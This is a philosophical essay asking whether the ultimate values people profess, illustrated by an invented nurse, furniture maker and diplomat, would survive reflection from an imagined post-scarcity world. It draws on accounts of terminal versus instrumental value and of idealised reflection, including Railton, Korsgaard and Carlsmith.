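# Whether people's stated ultimate values would survive reflection from an imagined world without scarcity

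## The question and its terms

When asked what matters to them, many people name something they value for its own sake, such as the relief of suffering, knowledge, or the good of their country. How far to believe such an answer is a question for ethics and for metaethics, the study of what values are and what makes claims about them true. One way to probe an answer is a thought experiment. The person imagines living in lasting abundance, where meeting everyone's material needs costs almost nothing, and reconsiders their answer from that standpoint, called the post-scarcity vantage point. If the answer has lost its appeal from there, it may seem that the person never held the value very deeply.

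Three invented people serve as examples. Mara, a nurse, says her one ultimate aim is to relieve suffering. Tomas, a furniture maker, says his is excellence in his work. Ines, who works in her country's foreign ministry, says hers is the standing of her nation. These are their professed values, meaning what they say they value, whether or not it guides them.

Each of them then imagines the world of abundance. Mara thinks most of the suffering she now treats would be gone. Some grief and loneliness would remain, but she doubts she would build her life around relieving them, and pictures spending her time with friends and playing the cello. Tomas expects to go on making furniture, but with less urgency, since he would have no rent to pay and no clients to win. He cannot tell how much of his present care over a joint comes from having to earn a living. Ines reports the largest change. In the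 imagined world, her nation's rank looks to her like a leftover from the days when countries competed for oil and farmland, and she thinks she would be faintly embarrassed to have cared about it.

Each report is a predicted change, meaning that the person expects they would value something different under the imagined conditions. None of the three has lived in such a world.

### Ends and means

A value is terminal if its holder wants the thing for its own sake, and instrumental if they want it only for what they expect it to bring about. English blurs the difference because the verb "want" covers both. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) gives the example of someone who wants to save his sister from pneumonia and wants to give her penicillin. He wants to give her the penicillin only because he expects it to save her, and if he thought it would kill her,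 he would fight just as hard to keep it away from her. His wish that she live does not depend on what else he expects her survival to bring about.

Yudkowsky raises the obvious objection himself. Suppose that saving the sister would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. The brother would weep and withhold the drug. So his wish to save her does depend on consequences after all, and yet nobody would say that he had only ever wanted her alive as a means to something else. To get round this, Yudkowsky drops English for a small piece of decision theory. Let U(O) be a number for how good an outcome O is, and P(O | A) the probability of that outcome if the agent takes action A. The expected utility of an action is then

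EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A), summed over all outcomes O,

and the agent picks the action with the highest total. Set U at 1 if the sister lives and 0 if she dies, with a 0.9 chance of survival on penicillin and 0.3 without it. Giving the drug scores 0.9 and withholding it scores 0.3. Terminal values belong to U. Instrumental values belong to P, the agent's beliefs about what leads to what. If the brother came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, his wish to give it would reverse while U stayed exactly as it was. The black hole stops being a puzzle too, since "sister recovers, then Earth destroyed" is now one outcome with one (very low) utility.

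The suspicion about Mara, Tomas and Ines rests mostly on this picture. An instrumental value lasts only as long as the person expects it to serve some further end. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a man about to drive out for chocolate hears that an earthquake has destroyed the shop's supply, so he takes the car keys back out of his pocket. Giving up the keys loses him nothing he cared about. Abundance would cut many links between means and ends at once, especially those that run through money and security. Whatever a person stops valuing in a world without scarcity may well have been instrumental all along.

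The same formalism also gives a reason for caution, because it assigns utilities to whole outcomes. A person could give excellent work a high utility in a world that needs furniture and a lower one in a world that does not, without any change in their U. To an observer, their behaviour would look much like that of someone who had only ever wanted the income.

People also cannot simply tell by introspection which case is theirs. Yudkowsky doubts that the brain clearly separates means from ends. Someone who wants to ban guns in order to cut crime may take a moment to notice that cutting crime is itself a means to protecting lives and happiness. He thinks questions of the form "would you do X if Y?" can often trace where a value comes from, though he warns that misleading dilemmas are common. The abundance thought experiment is a question of this form, where Y is an unusually large change in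 circumstances.

Philosophers have older methods for the same purpose. One is to keep asking why something is good. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), helping people is good because it meets their needs, meeting their needs is good because it pleases them, and eventually the only answer left is that it just is good. Another is the isolation test of the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore, who asked which things would still be good if they existed entirely alone. The abundance test is less extreme, since it removes one circumstance and leaves the rest in place. Mara's aim shows a problem with complete isolation, because relief cannot exist without suffering to relieve.

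### Two distinctions that look like one

Christine Korsgaard's *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983) gives a classic diagnosis of the trouble over Mara's aim. It argues that philosophers had confused two separate contrasts. The first is whether people value a thing for its own sake or for the sake of something else. The second is whether the thing's goodness comes from the thing itself or from some outside source or condition. "Valued for its own sake" belongs to the first contrast, and "valuable independently of circumstances" belongs to the second. A person can therefore value something as an end even though its worth depends on conditions that might not hold.

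Her best-known example is a mink coat. People who want one would not accept a warmer plastic parka instead, so they do not want it merely as a means to warmth. But if human beings did not feel the cold, nobody would have thought of coats. Happiness is another example. Rae Langton (2007) explains in *Objective and Unconditioned Value* that, for Kant, everyone wants happiness for its own sake, but it is good only when accompanied by a good will.

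Korsgaard's later work comes much closer to the cases of Mara, Tomas and Ines. In *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value* (1986), she reads Aristotle as separating conditional ends, which people rightly pursue for their own sake given how human life is, from an unconditional end that would make human life worth choosing. Her examples of conditional ends are medicine, soldiering and politics. A doctor can devote a whole life to curing people for its own sake, but that life makes sense only because people fall ill. Korsgaard then imagines a world without illness, poverty or injustice and asks what would be worth doing there. If the doctor's life were the only good one, life would have no point once everyone was healthy.

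Korsgaard also discusses an architect, who is much like Tomas but in another trade. Building a house is a process because it ends when the house is finished, and its purpose is the house. But an architect who loves the work starts another house as soon as she finishes one, and looks for chances to build. For her, building has become an activity, something she does for its own sake, although she can do it only while somebody needs and will enjoy a house.

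On this reading, Aristotle only partly supports the sceptic about Mara. He would rank her aim below one that would still have a point in a perfect world, but he would not say that she had been pursuing it as a means.

Not everyone accepts that the two contrasts are distinct. On the traditional view, valuing a thing for its own sake is the same as valuing it for the properties it has in itself, so a terminal value could not depend on outside conditions. *A Distinction in Value* (1999), by Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen, describes this view and argues against it. In *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, Miles Tucker challenges the examples themselves. If the coat is good as an end partly because it is useful, and useful because warmth is good, then the coat is good because warmth is good. But a thing that is good as an end is not supposed to get its value from the value of something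 else. He suggests that people's feelings for such objects are better described as sentimental value.

Tucker's argument seems strong against coats. It settles less about Mara, partly because he is asking what is good as an end, and a person can value something as an end whether or not it is good as one. But it is useful for showing that her sentence "relieving suffering is my one ultimate aim" can be read in two ways. If relieving suffering is good only because it is good that people not suffer, then her terminal value was always that people not suffer, and abundance would largely satisfy that value instead of exposing it. If she prizes the work of relieving suffering, abundance would take most of that work away.

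Langton points out that some values are neither terminal nor instrumental. A man may treasure his wedding ring because of his marriage, not for itself or for its effects. Ines may value her nation's standing in the same way, because she associates it with her parents and the language she grew up in. There is no obvious reason why abundance should weaken such a value.

### Saying, doing and endorsing

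The discussion so far assumes that the three have accurately described what they value now. That assumption is generous, because what a person says they value, what guides their conduct, and what they would endorse on reflection can differ.

Ines might talk about the nation's standing at every dinner but choose each posting to advance her career. She need not be lying. *The Life-Goals Framework* (Gloor, 2022), an essay on how people come to have aims they treat as ultimate, describes people who mainly like the thought of caring about an objective, or like others to see them as someone who does. Gloor suggests that in the more thorough cases of self-deception, the person works to maintain the belief that they care while pursuing ordinary needs. People can also care about ideals they don't profess. Tomas might shrug when asked about his ideals, then stay up until two in the morning to redo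 a drawer that no customer would have noticed.

It is harder to find out what a person would endorse on reflection, since nobody has finished reflecting. Philosophers use the term "idealised values" for what someone would value after thinking under specified better conditions, such as full information and unlimited time. Gloor warns that this reflection may have no single result. The options might go on looking equally open, and small differences at the start might change where the person ends up. In that case, the person's values are under-defined.

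What people say they would value in a world without scarcity is hard to interpret as evidence, because it is itself another stated value. Mara's remark about the cello might reflect what has guided her all along, what she would endorse after long thought, or only what she likes to imagine when she is tired.

### The inference

With these terms in place, the reasoning from a predicted change to a loosely held value goes as follows.

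1. A terminal value does not depend on circumstances.
2. This value would fade in lasting abundance.
3. Therefore it was never terminal, only loosely held.

If terminal values never depend on circumstances, and this one does, then it is not terminal. This argument holds only if both steps are true under the same meaning of "depend on circumstances", which can mean at least three things. The person may want the thing for its effects, as with the penicillin. The thing may have worth only under some condition, as with the doctor's work. Or the person might stop caring if their situation changed, which is a fact about their psychology and not about the worth of anything. Step 1 is close to true by definition in the first sense, but step 2, as Mara, Tomas and Ines report it, is about their caring less, which is the third. Whether any one meaning fits both steps is the main issue in deciding whether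 a predicted change can show that a value was never terminal. The pragmatist John Dewey would have rejected step 1 outright. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that an end in one context is a means in another, so any timeless list of ends is a mistake.

Step 2 is a prediction, and several kinds of evidence bear on it. Conceptual analysis can clarify what the absence of scarcity would change in the person imagining it, and whether a value has faded or there is merely no longer any occasion to act on it. Historical research has tracked how values changed in populations that became far more secure than their grandparents were. Psychologists have also measured how well people predict changes in themselves, which matters because Ines can only guess tonight how she would change.

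Step 3 makes two claims. "Never terminal" describes the kind of value it was, and "loosely held" is about how firmly the person held it. Either can be true without the other. A father may cling to his wages, which he wants only to feed his children, and a student may love chess for its own sake yet give it up without regret. Testing whether a value was loosely held requires signs of commitment that don't assume the answer, such as what a person gives up for the value and whether they guard it against change. Experiments on how easily people's stated values shift are also relevant.

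Treating the view from abundance as a discovery about Mara, and not just as a change in her, also assumes that she would see better from there, which none of the steps states. Theories of idealised values are meant to explain when a changed standpoint is a better one. Even if the whole argument succeeded for Mara, Tomas and Ines, it would only remove the answers they gave. It would not show whether they would then care about the same things.

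## How reflection under ideal conditions is meant to reveal what a person values

People trust some of their changes of mind more than others. David Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart but does not know that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. He also imagines that he has never tasted pineapple and has no desire for it, though he would love it. In both cases, what the person would want if they knew more looks like a better guide to what is good for them than what they want now.

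People can be wrong about values only if what is valuable can differ from what they currently approve of. The blog post *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) considers a crude relativism on which an act is wrong for you simply because you disapprove of it. If that were true, nobody could hold a mistaken moral attitude, so moral progress would be impossible and reflection would have no purpose. Theorists of idealised values allow for error without appealing to an outside authority, by comparing each person with an improved version of themselves. Sobel traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who proposed that the better of two options is the one people prefer when they are fully acquainted with both.

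### From the actual person to the improved one

Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) explains the steps using a traveller called Lonnie, who is abroad, homesick and feeling ill, and craves a tall glass of milk. Railton imagines giving him perfect powers of thought and imagination, and every fact about his own body, mind, history and surroundings. This idealised Lonnie, called Lonnie-Plus, can see that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk would make him worse, and that plenty of clear fluids would soon make him feel better.

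Railton then asks what Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want if he were back in Lonnie's position, dehydrated and ignorant, rather than what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself. The answer is clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for Lonnie whatever he craves.

Railton's question is worded in a roundabout way because becoming Lonnie-Plus changes a person, and some of what the improved person wants will only reflect that change. For instance, Lonnie-Plus wants no more information for himself because he already has all there is. Concluding that Lonnie should therefore stop asking questions would be an example of what philosophers call the conditional fallacy. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), a post on the same blog, presents Railton's question as a way to avoid this mistake.

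Mara's report about abundance could lead to the same mistake. The Mara who lives in abundance wants friends and the cello for herself. Following Railton's pattern, Mara should instead ask what that other Mara, knowing all about the ward in the present world, would want the nurse on that ward to care about. The answer might well be the patients.

Railton admits that the device may not work perfectly. An improved person may be unable to set aside desires that the improvement itself produced, and even asking people ordinary questions about their preferences tends to disturb those preferences. He also accepts that a fully informed advisor might recommend something repulsive, since some people may need unappetising things to flourish.

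### Brandt, Smith and Rawls

Richard Brandt, whose work influenced Railton, proposed a process that does not involve an advisor. He called it cognitive psychotherapy, though it has little to do with the therapy of that name. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at a suitable moment, and finds out which desires survive. Loeb (1995) reports that Brandt counted as rational only the desires that would withstand "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic". Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, discusses Brandt's case of a Harvard professor with an offer from Los Angeles. The professor would already prefer the new post if the thought of cutting himself off from Harvard did not appal him, and that aversion may be one that would fade under cognitive psychotherapy.

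One worry is that picturing the facts enough times might weaken almost any desire, whatever its merits. Brandt answered that a desire is irrational only to the extent that the process would actually weaken it. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self* rejects this answer because "would actually" still describes an imaginary case. That seems too quick, since a vase that would break if dropped differs from one that could conceivably break, even if both stay on the shelf. But Brandt's answer doesn't resolve the worry about merit. If Mara pictured her patients' pain every night for a year and ended up numb, he would have to call her concern for them irrational, unless he could show that something other than the facts had numbed her.

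Brandt's process starts from the desires a person already has. Michael Smith (2025), in *The Ethics of Agency*, thinks that ideal reflection would also supply some new ones. He begins with Bernard Williams's view that people have reason to do whatever they would want themselves to do if their reasoning had no faults. For Williams, the only faults are ignorance, false or unjustified beliefs and failures to connect means with ends, so correcting them leaves terminal values unchanged. Smith objects that ideal agents must have the fullest capacity to know the world and get what they want in it, and must have it securely, not by luck. A person's capacities aren't secure if their earlier self might just as easily have neglected or sabotaged them. Smith argues that the most straightforward explanation of this security is that ideal agents want, for its own sake, to have these capacities and not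 to interfere with their use. Because other people can also damage an agent's capacities, he extends the desire to everyone's capacities.

A follower of Williams could reply that someone might be perfectly informed and effective today without any guarantee about tomorrow. Even if Smith is right, reflection would give Mara an end that she may not have now, and it would give Tomas and Ines the same one, so it could not show what each of them valued before reflecting.

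Smith describes John Rawls's method, which requires no imaginary person. People start from moral judgements about particular cases that they are confident in once they know the facts. Suppose Mara is sure she was right to wake a dying man so that he could say goodbye to his brother, although it hurt him. She looks for a principle that supports this judgement and tries the principle on other cases. When it clashes with one of her judgements, she revises whichever she is less sure of, and she continues until nothing more needs changing. Rawls called the result a narrow reflective equilibrium. It becomes a wide one if she also considers rival principles and other people's reasons for holding them. Smith objects that Rawls does not settle where people should begin. Two people who start from different convictions can each reach equilibrium, and someone who starts from vile ones may still hold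 them at the end.

Brandt asks which desires are rational, Railton what is good for someone, Smith what someone has reason to do, and Rawls which moral beliefs someone can justify. None of them is trying to find out what a person values now. A sceptic who uses their methods to argue that Mara doesn't really value her professed aim is also assuming that the values she would end up with are the ones she had all along.

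### Which improvements could change Mara's aim

More facts would mostly change Mara's choice of means. If she learned that a sedative she often gives leaves patients more frightened, she would stop giving it, but her aim would stay the same. Facts about herself might change how she sees the aim itself. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a 2021 essay on the limits of idealised values, imagines a woman who is passionate about a cause but would reject her own enthusiasm if she knew it came from wanting to impress a friend. Mara might similarly discover that she first talked about relieving suffering to please a ward sister she admired. She might then feel that the aim was never really hers, or she might not mind, since plenty of people acquire good aims through admiration. Knowing where the aim came from does not determine which reaction follows.

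In another of Carlsmith's examples, a man knows that $10,000 would save several lives if he gave it to a malaria charity, but he is inclined to buy a grand piano. If he pictured those lives vividly, he would want to give the money away, even though he had learned no new fact. Vividness might also change how Mara describes her ultimate goal. If she pictured a ward where nobody suffers because everyone is permanently sedated, she might realise that she had never wanted the mere absence of suffering.

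The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare relied heavily on exercises of this sort. According to Smith, he expected that people who vividly imagined the position of everyone affected by an act would become utilitarians, who favour whatever best satisfies everyone's preferences. Early in his career, though, he accepted that some people would end up with quite different ideals, or with no universal ideals at all.

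Consistency bears most directly on Mara's professed value, because she says that relieving suffering is her only ultimate aim. Suppose she also thinks it wrong to lie to a patient about his prognosis, even when the lie would spare him pain and do no other harm. These views are inconsistent, so she has to give one up, but logic alone doesn't determine which. Similarly, a traveller in Carlsmith's essay prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, and pays for each exchange of tickets. The traveller has good reason to break this cycle, but could do so by reversing any of the three preferences.

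Imagining Mara free from weakness of will requires already knowing what she values, because one has to decide which of her wishes is the weakness. With perfect self-control she would finish the course in palliative care that she keeps putting off, which seems to change what she does but not her aim. Her evenings with the cello are harder to judge. Perfect self-control would end them if they are a temptation, but if they express something she values, it might mean that she finally learned to refuse extra shifts.

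### One mind and many lives

Connie Rosati (1995), who named these theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts, says part of their appeal is that they seem to provide a standard for comparing lives that otherwise have no common measure, even if nobody could use it when making a choice. An advisor who compares whole lives needs to know what each would be like from the inside, and it is an open question whether any single mind could make that comparison.

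Sobel himself raised a doubt about this in 1994, arguing in a passage quoted by Murphy (1999) that the limitations the theory removes play a fundamental part in how people come to value things. Mara might have become a hospice nurse, a touring cellist, or a banker who seldom thought about illness. An advisor would have to feel the appeal of each life while remembering the others. But the banker's contentment may depend on not having the nurse's memories, and some of the nurse's tenderness may depend on not knowing which of her patients will recover. An advisor who knew everything might therefore be unable to appreciate either life as Mara would while living it.

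Rosati's own objection is about authority. She thinks a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, as Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her article. A fully informed stranger who happened to develop out of Mara might not meet this condition. Rosati also argues that full-information theorists identify people with their current motives, and so cannot properly address what kind of person to become. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are part of what motivates them. On this view, if Mara wishes she cared more about her patients, that wish enters the process from the start. This reply deals with ideals Mara already has, but it does little to show that an advisor could hold three incompatible lives in mind at once.

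How the advisor receives the facts could also matter. Mara could learn of the same deaths from a number in a spreadsheet or from a list of eleven names. Both are accurate, but the names would probably move her more. Asking for the most vivid presentation does not help, because making one thing vivid makes others less noticeable. The eleven names draw attention to the individuals, while a chart of death rates over twenty years shows how much the ward has improved.

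Railton saw a related problem about the order in which people learn things, and he hoped to solve it by building up from small cases. It seems fairly definite how Lonnie's desires would change if he learned one fact about milk, and a long series of such changes might lead to Lonnie-Plus. But this works only if the order doesn't affect the final result, which Railton calls a big "if". He adds that people with similar beliefs tend to have similar desires, so specifying everything the advisor believes might largely determine what the advisor wants. This is weak support, because among ordinary people a shared upbringing could produce both the similar beliefs and the similar desires, and what people want also affects what they bother to learn.

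### Why improve the person at all?

David Enoch (2005) attacks the whole approach in *Why idealize?*. As Sobel sets out the argument, changing a watch's battery makes sense because there is a correct time for the watch to show. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, any reading would be right and a flat battery wouldn't matter. Subjectivists face a similar problem because they think that people's attitudes make things good for them. If Lonnie's desire for milk makes milk good for him, there seems to be nothing for Lonnie-Plus to get right.

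Enoch offers subjectivists a dilemma. They can rely on people's actual desires, which suits their theory but gives plainly bad answers, as in the milk example. Or they can rely on improved desires, which give better answers, but then the only good reason for preferring them is that they track something independent of desire. He doesn't think giving the right answers is enough to justify using improved desires, because countless other theories could be made to fit those answers too. He also rejects the defense that people ordinarily inform themselves before deciding what is good for them, since he takes this to show that they assume there is something to find out. He concedes that his objection does not apply to subjectivists who openly set out to revise the ordinary way of thinking about value.

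Sobel replies that information shows people what the options are really like. He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers have people cleanse their palates, come equally hungry and taste the flavours in varying order, so that they react to the ice cream and not to the toothpaste they used that morning. The testers don't need a view about which flavour should win, so they are not assuming an independent truth about which is best. Enoch answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, and Dale Dorsey argues that both sides have missed the different roles that idealisation can play. He thinks that subjectivism itself requires some idealisation, though not the kind most subjectivists have in mind.

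Sobel's answer seems right about tastes. It explains why an advisor should have facts and a vivid imagination. It explains less well why she should have consistent desires or a strong will, neither of which helps her know what anything is like. It also fits some values less well, such as Ines's concern for her nation's standing. Sobel deliberately limits his reply to well-being, and this concern is not obviously about her own well-being. Ines might want her country to be respected long after her death, which she can't sample in advance because she will never experience it.

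Enoch's argument does not apply to a more modest use of reflection. Someone who only wants to know what Mara values now, without claiming that her valuing something makes it good, has an independent fact to look for. Improving the conditions for her reflection would then be much like changing the battery. But this assumes that Mara already has definite values for reflection to find, which Carlsmith questions.

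### Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith examines the view, which had been something like his own best guess, that a thing is valuable relative to a person if, and because, that person would have certain attitudes towards it after some process of idealisation. "Because" means that these attitudes make the thing valuable, so the idealised person isn't just good at detecting values that exist anyway.

To show why this is difficult, Carlsmith describes an imaginary robot whose designers have written its goal, making paperclips, in a particular place in its design. Anyone could make the robot cleverer and better informed and then check that the goal was still there, but they would not need to, because they could read the goal directly. Carlsmith assumes that human values are not written in any such place. People's beliefs, wishes and habits of thought form a tangle, and idealisation is meant to turn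 this tangle into a definite set of values. So one can't require the process to preserve the person's values or to find their true ones, because on this view the process determines what those values are, and there are none until it has finished.

An account of ideal reflection must distinguish reflection from other things that change a person's values, such as a blow to the head. Carlsmith argues that this is surprisingly hard to do. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or bad logic but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would do the same to him thinks it would brainwash him, though after reading it he would say it had opened his eyes. It is unclear whether his idealised self should have read it. Requiring full information makes the problem worse. A being with full information might need a brain the size of a galaxy, and might recommend filling the world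 with intricate patterns of light whose appeal it could not explain to the original person. That person would have to decide whether the being had discovered something precious or gone wrong.

One way to choose a procedure for reflection is to look for one that is best in itself, whatever the person thinks of it. Full information is the strongest candidate, because someone who has it is missing no facts about the world. But if people cannot work out from the facts they have now which ends to pursue, or how to settle conflicts between those ends, then having all the facts may not help either. People might also reach different conclusions depending on the order in which they learn the facts. And a philosopher who adds empathy, calmness or a particular version of reflective equilibrium to the procedure is already making a choice that expresses values.

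Asking the person which procedure they trust may not help, because people may be as divided about procedures as about anything else. Mara might trust a year of solitude when she is tired and a year of argument with other nurses when she is rested. It is also unclear why her views about how to reflect should overrule the rest of what she cares about, since both are just her attitudes. And if her present choice of procedure is final, she cannot be wrong about it, even though some people would choose procedures that cut off inquiry early.

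Using the procedure that Mara would choose if she were wiser doesn't settle which procedure to use, because deciding what counts as wiser also requires a procedure. Requiring a procedure to approve of itself rules out very little, since someone brainwashed into loving paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing. Someone designing a procedure can also always add more checks, such as using a hundred copies of Mara instead of ten, or having them think for a million years instead of a thousand, and there is no obvious place to stop.

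Carlsmith considers two responses to the worry that different ways of idealising a person could yield different values. Most sensible procedures may yield similar values, in which case the choice between them hardly matters. Or the results may differ, but people can tolerate some vagueness about what they value, as they do about who counts as bald. Even very different idealised selves might agree on a good deal, and he doubts, for example, that many of his own would want to eat as many bricks as possible.

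Carlsmith finally considers the idealised selves' own choices. A person might decide what to do by asking what they would do with full information. Once they have that information, the only possible answer is whatever they now choose, so the question can no longer guide them. Carlsmith concludes that people must partly create their values by choosing, and that they do so throughout reflection, not only at the end. He thinks this brings the view closer to existentialism than many of its supporters realise. When a friend worried that his own idealised self might turn out to be a monster, Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject that self. Idealised selves can advise people, who still have to decide how far to listen to them.

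### How much is left to discover

Carlsmith's argument does not show that reasonable procedures would give different answers. That is partly an empirical question, and he only guesses that people's reflection is fairly sensitive to where it starts. Even if the answers do differ, it may not follow that people create their values. His example of the person with nobody left to consult works best if the advisor has to make a judgement or a choice. He accepts that it may not work for attitudes such as desires, which can simply arise in people. Lonnie-Plus, for instance, learns about dehydration and finds that he wants clear fluids, without having to decide to want them. So Brandt and Railton can avoid the conclusion that people create their values, although they still need to say which procedure counts and why.

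Even if Carlsmith is right about everything else, Mara can still learn some things by reflecting. She can find out that a sedative makes her patients worse, or how she would react to a particular reflection procedure, such as a month's leave, whether or not she lets that reaction guide her. If every procedure she could take seriously led to the same answer, it would be odd to deny that she had learned something about herself. Reflection is probably most reliable for ruling things out. For example, almost any version of Mara would refuse to end suffering by sedating everyone for life.

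It would be much harder to discover that the cello was what she had really valued all along. If a year of solitude led her to music and a year of argument led her back to the ward, and she trusted both equally, her values would be under-defined on this point, and neither result would have revealed an earlier fact about what she valued. If she then chose music, she would be deciding what to value from then on, and her choice would not be evidence that she had cared only loosely about her patients before.

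In a more cautious kind of reflection, a person takes small steps and endorses each one before taking the next. Mara might catch up on sleep, then take some time away from work, then talk to patients she treated years ago. Carlsmith has accepted this as a reasonable process to defer to. At every stage, someone recognisably like Mara can judge whether the last step was an improvement. But once she has removed the obvious sources of error, she still has to decide which further changes would count as improvements, which raises the hard questions about procedure again.

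The conditions in which people reflect can also influence what they conclude without teaching them anything. Carlsmith sometimes imagines a ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time. The ghost starts out wanting status as much as he does, but it lives outside society and can no longer win status in the usual ways. He expects it to lose interest in status as it comes to see him as one creature among many. The ghost may have understood something about status, or it may merely have lost touch with everyone whose opinion used to matter to it. If Ines reflected from that position, her concern for her nation's rank might fade for either reason, and she could not tell which from the fading alone.

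## What changes when people imagine their values from a world without scarcity

Railton's Lonnie became Lonnie-Plus by learning things, and the rest of his life could stay the same. Someone who imagines living in lasting abundance learns much less. Mara already knows what her patients go through, and Ines already knows that countries compete for oil. The exercise mainly asks them to imagine having different needs, neighbours and ways to spend their time, and then to report what they would care about in that life. Their answers could change because they noticed something, which would be much like Lonnie's case, or because they imagined different circumstances, which would not.

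### How much abundance

Writers who imagine abundance imagine different amounts of it. John Maynard Keynes, in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), predicted that within a hundred years the standard of life in progressive countries would be four to eight times higher. By then, he thought, humanity might have solved the "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence. He still suggested a fifteen-hour work week, partly to share out the remaining jobs and partly because most people would be discontented without any work.

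In *Of Justice*, David Hume imagines a world without any work. Nature provides food and drink, the weather makes clothes unnecessary, and people fill their days with music, poetry, contemplation and friendship. Bernard Suits (1978) goes further in *The Grasshopper*. His characters discuss a future in which machines read people's minds and produce a house for anyone who wants one. Nobody is ill or short of company, so nobody has to do anything to get something else.

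Mara's answer depends on which of these worlds she imagines. Where meeting material needs costs almost nothing, human effort may still matter a great deal. A widower may want someone to sit with him, a child needs a teacher, and neighbours who have fallen out need somebody they both trust. Mara expected some grief and loneliness to remain, so she was imagining a world of this kind, which is all the post-scarcity vantage point requires. If she instead imagined Suits's world, where nobody needs comforting, and predicted that she would lose all interest in her aim, the extra change would come from that added assumption and not from anything about her.

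In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* (2022), Gloor describes his "favorite thinking environment" for working out one's idealised values, a comfortable campus or a mansion by a lake. A superintelligent AI adviser there knows many schools of philosophy and tries to stay neutral between them. The person can talk to simulated historical figures, or live for a while in virtual reality as someone of another sex or class. They can also have copies of their younger self read the same authors in a different order, to see whether the copies reach different conclusions. The outside world stands still, so nobody gets sicker while they think. At the end, they give the adviser an exact statement of their values.

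This environment would give Mara far more information than an evening's daydream. But Gloor warns that it would also have other effects, and several of those he lists would come with ordinary abundance too.

### What the move alters

Abundance would make many means pointless. Tomas would stop sending invoices, flattering clients and checking the price of oak, and he would not miss any of it. But his care over a joint both sells cabinets and pleases him. Without the need for income, he may find that the pleasure was always enough. Or he may find that he also needed a deadline and a demanding client to keep him working long enough to start enjoying it. So if he gradually stopped making furniture in the imagined world, it would not follow that he had only wanted the money. He may have valued the work for other reasons and still needed the prospect of payment to keep doing it.

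Mara would have few people left to help. She never valued her patients as a means to something else, so this differs from losing something that was only useful. Having no patients need not mean she cares any less, whether she values people being free from suffering or the work of relieving it. She could check by imagining how she would react to a child in pain on the next street.

People would also lose their sense of urgency. Gloor quotes Nate Soares, who wrote in *On Caring* that wanting to change the world takes a kind of desperation. It comes from realising that you would give your whole life to the world's hundredth-biggest problem if there weren't ninety-nine bigger ones. That feeling would be out of place in the thinking environment, where there is nobody to lift out of poverty and no race against time. Gloor expects that people there would be less likely to build an identity around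 solving some class of problems. Reflecting would feel less like a mission and more like writing a novel they had always wanted to write.

In a footnote, Gloor leaves open whether this is good or bad. The person's decision still matters a great deal because it determines where they will direct their concern, but they make it while imagining a world where all is well. Gloor thinks that unless they take precautions, they are more likely to see themselves as someone who keeps plans for a future utopia on track than as someone who fights present injustices and dangers.

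Urgency can distort people's sense of what matters. At the end of a double shift, Mara may feel that nothing matters except the ward, and after resting she may see that she had undervalued her friendships. But alarm can also be accurate. Someone who feels none in a burning building has missed the danger, and someone who recalls the fire from safety years later may underrate how much it mattered to get people out. Mara's calm suits the imagined world, but she would be mistaken to conclude from it that the ward never mattered much.

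One person, interviewed about the utopia they hoped for, described in some detail its food supply and population rules. When the interviewer asked what they themselves would do first, they had not worked it out. They had put so much of themselves into getting humanity there that they had left little room for being someone who lives there. They thought they might help to heal people who remembered the old world, or travel to see what others had become. A single daydream is not evidence of what people would value, but a person like this could plausibly arrive in utopia and find their old aim gone, even though they had been firmly committed to it.

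Competition for resources and standing would weaken. Gloor takes this point from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and who linked human deliberation closely to "a kind of resource gathering and competition". People argue partly to show that they are clever, loyal or rich. Gloor thinks reflection might become purer and more careful without this competition. But competition may also keep people from adopting values that they could not find the motivation to act on in everyday life. Without it, their values could diverge from what ordinarily motivates them, and perhaps become more extreme.

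Suppose Ines spends ten years in abundance and concludes that she loves every nation equally, and every living creature as much as her own mother. Nobody needs anything from her, so nothing tests the claim. In her present job, budget decisions would soon have shown her that she could not live by it. Her attachment to her own country may come partly from rivalry, but it has motivated her for years. Gloor says only that competition might guard against this kind of self-deception, and competition clearly also rewards people for displaying values they do not have. Still, if he is right, a value that fades when rivalry ends may have been sincere.

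People would stop thinking about some wants because those wants were already met. Someone who has just eaten does not think about food but still wants to be fed. After a century without threats, Ines might likewise stop thinking about her country's safety while still wanting it. Keynes expected that people whose basic needs were met would prefer to put their energy into other things.

People who have never been satisfied find it hard to predict what satisfaction will be like. Keynes quotes the epitaph an old cleaning woman wrote for herself, which looked forward to doing nothing for ever and ever. He remarks that people who work hard for a living long for leisure until they get it. Mara may be in the same position when she pictures friends and the cello at the end of a hard week, and her forecast might mostly reflect how tired she is.

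Abundance would also add options. Suppose Mara could realistically choose from three careers when she left school, and from three hundred in the imagined world. Choosing a different career from the longer list would not show that she was wrong about nursing.

Options that let people change themselves are the hardest to think about. In Gloor's environment, people can improve their own reasoning or try new kinds of emotion, and they would have to ask whether they still trusted the judgement of the person they became. He also describes traps. Someone might begin a short experiment with different kinds of pleasure, stay in it for centuries, and forget their original ideals. Or they might taste a sweet so delicious that they would give up everything else they valued for more of it. To them, this might feel like coming to accept a new morality.

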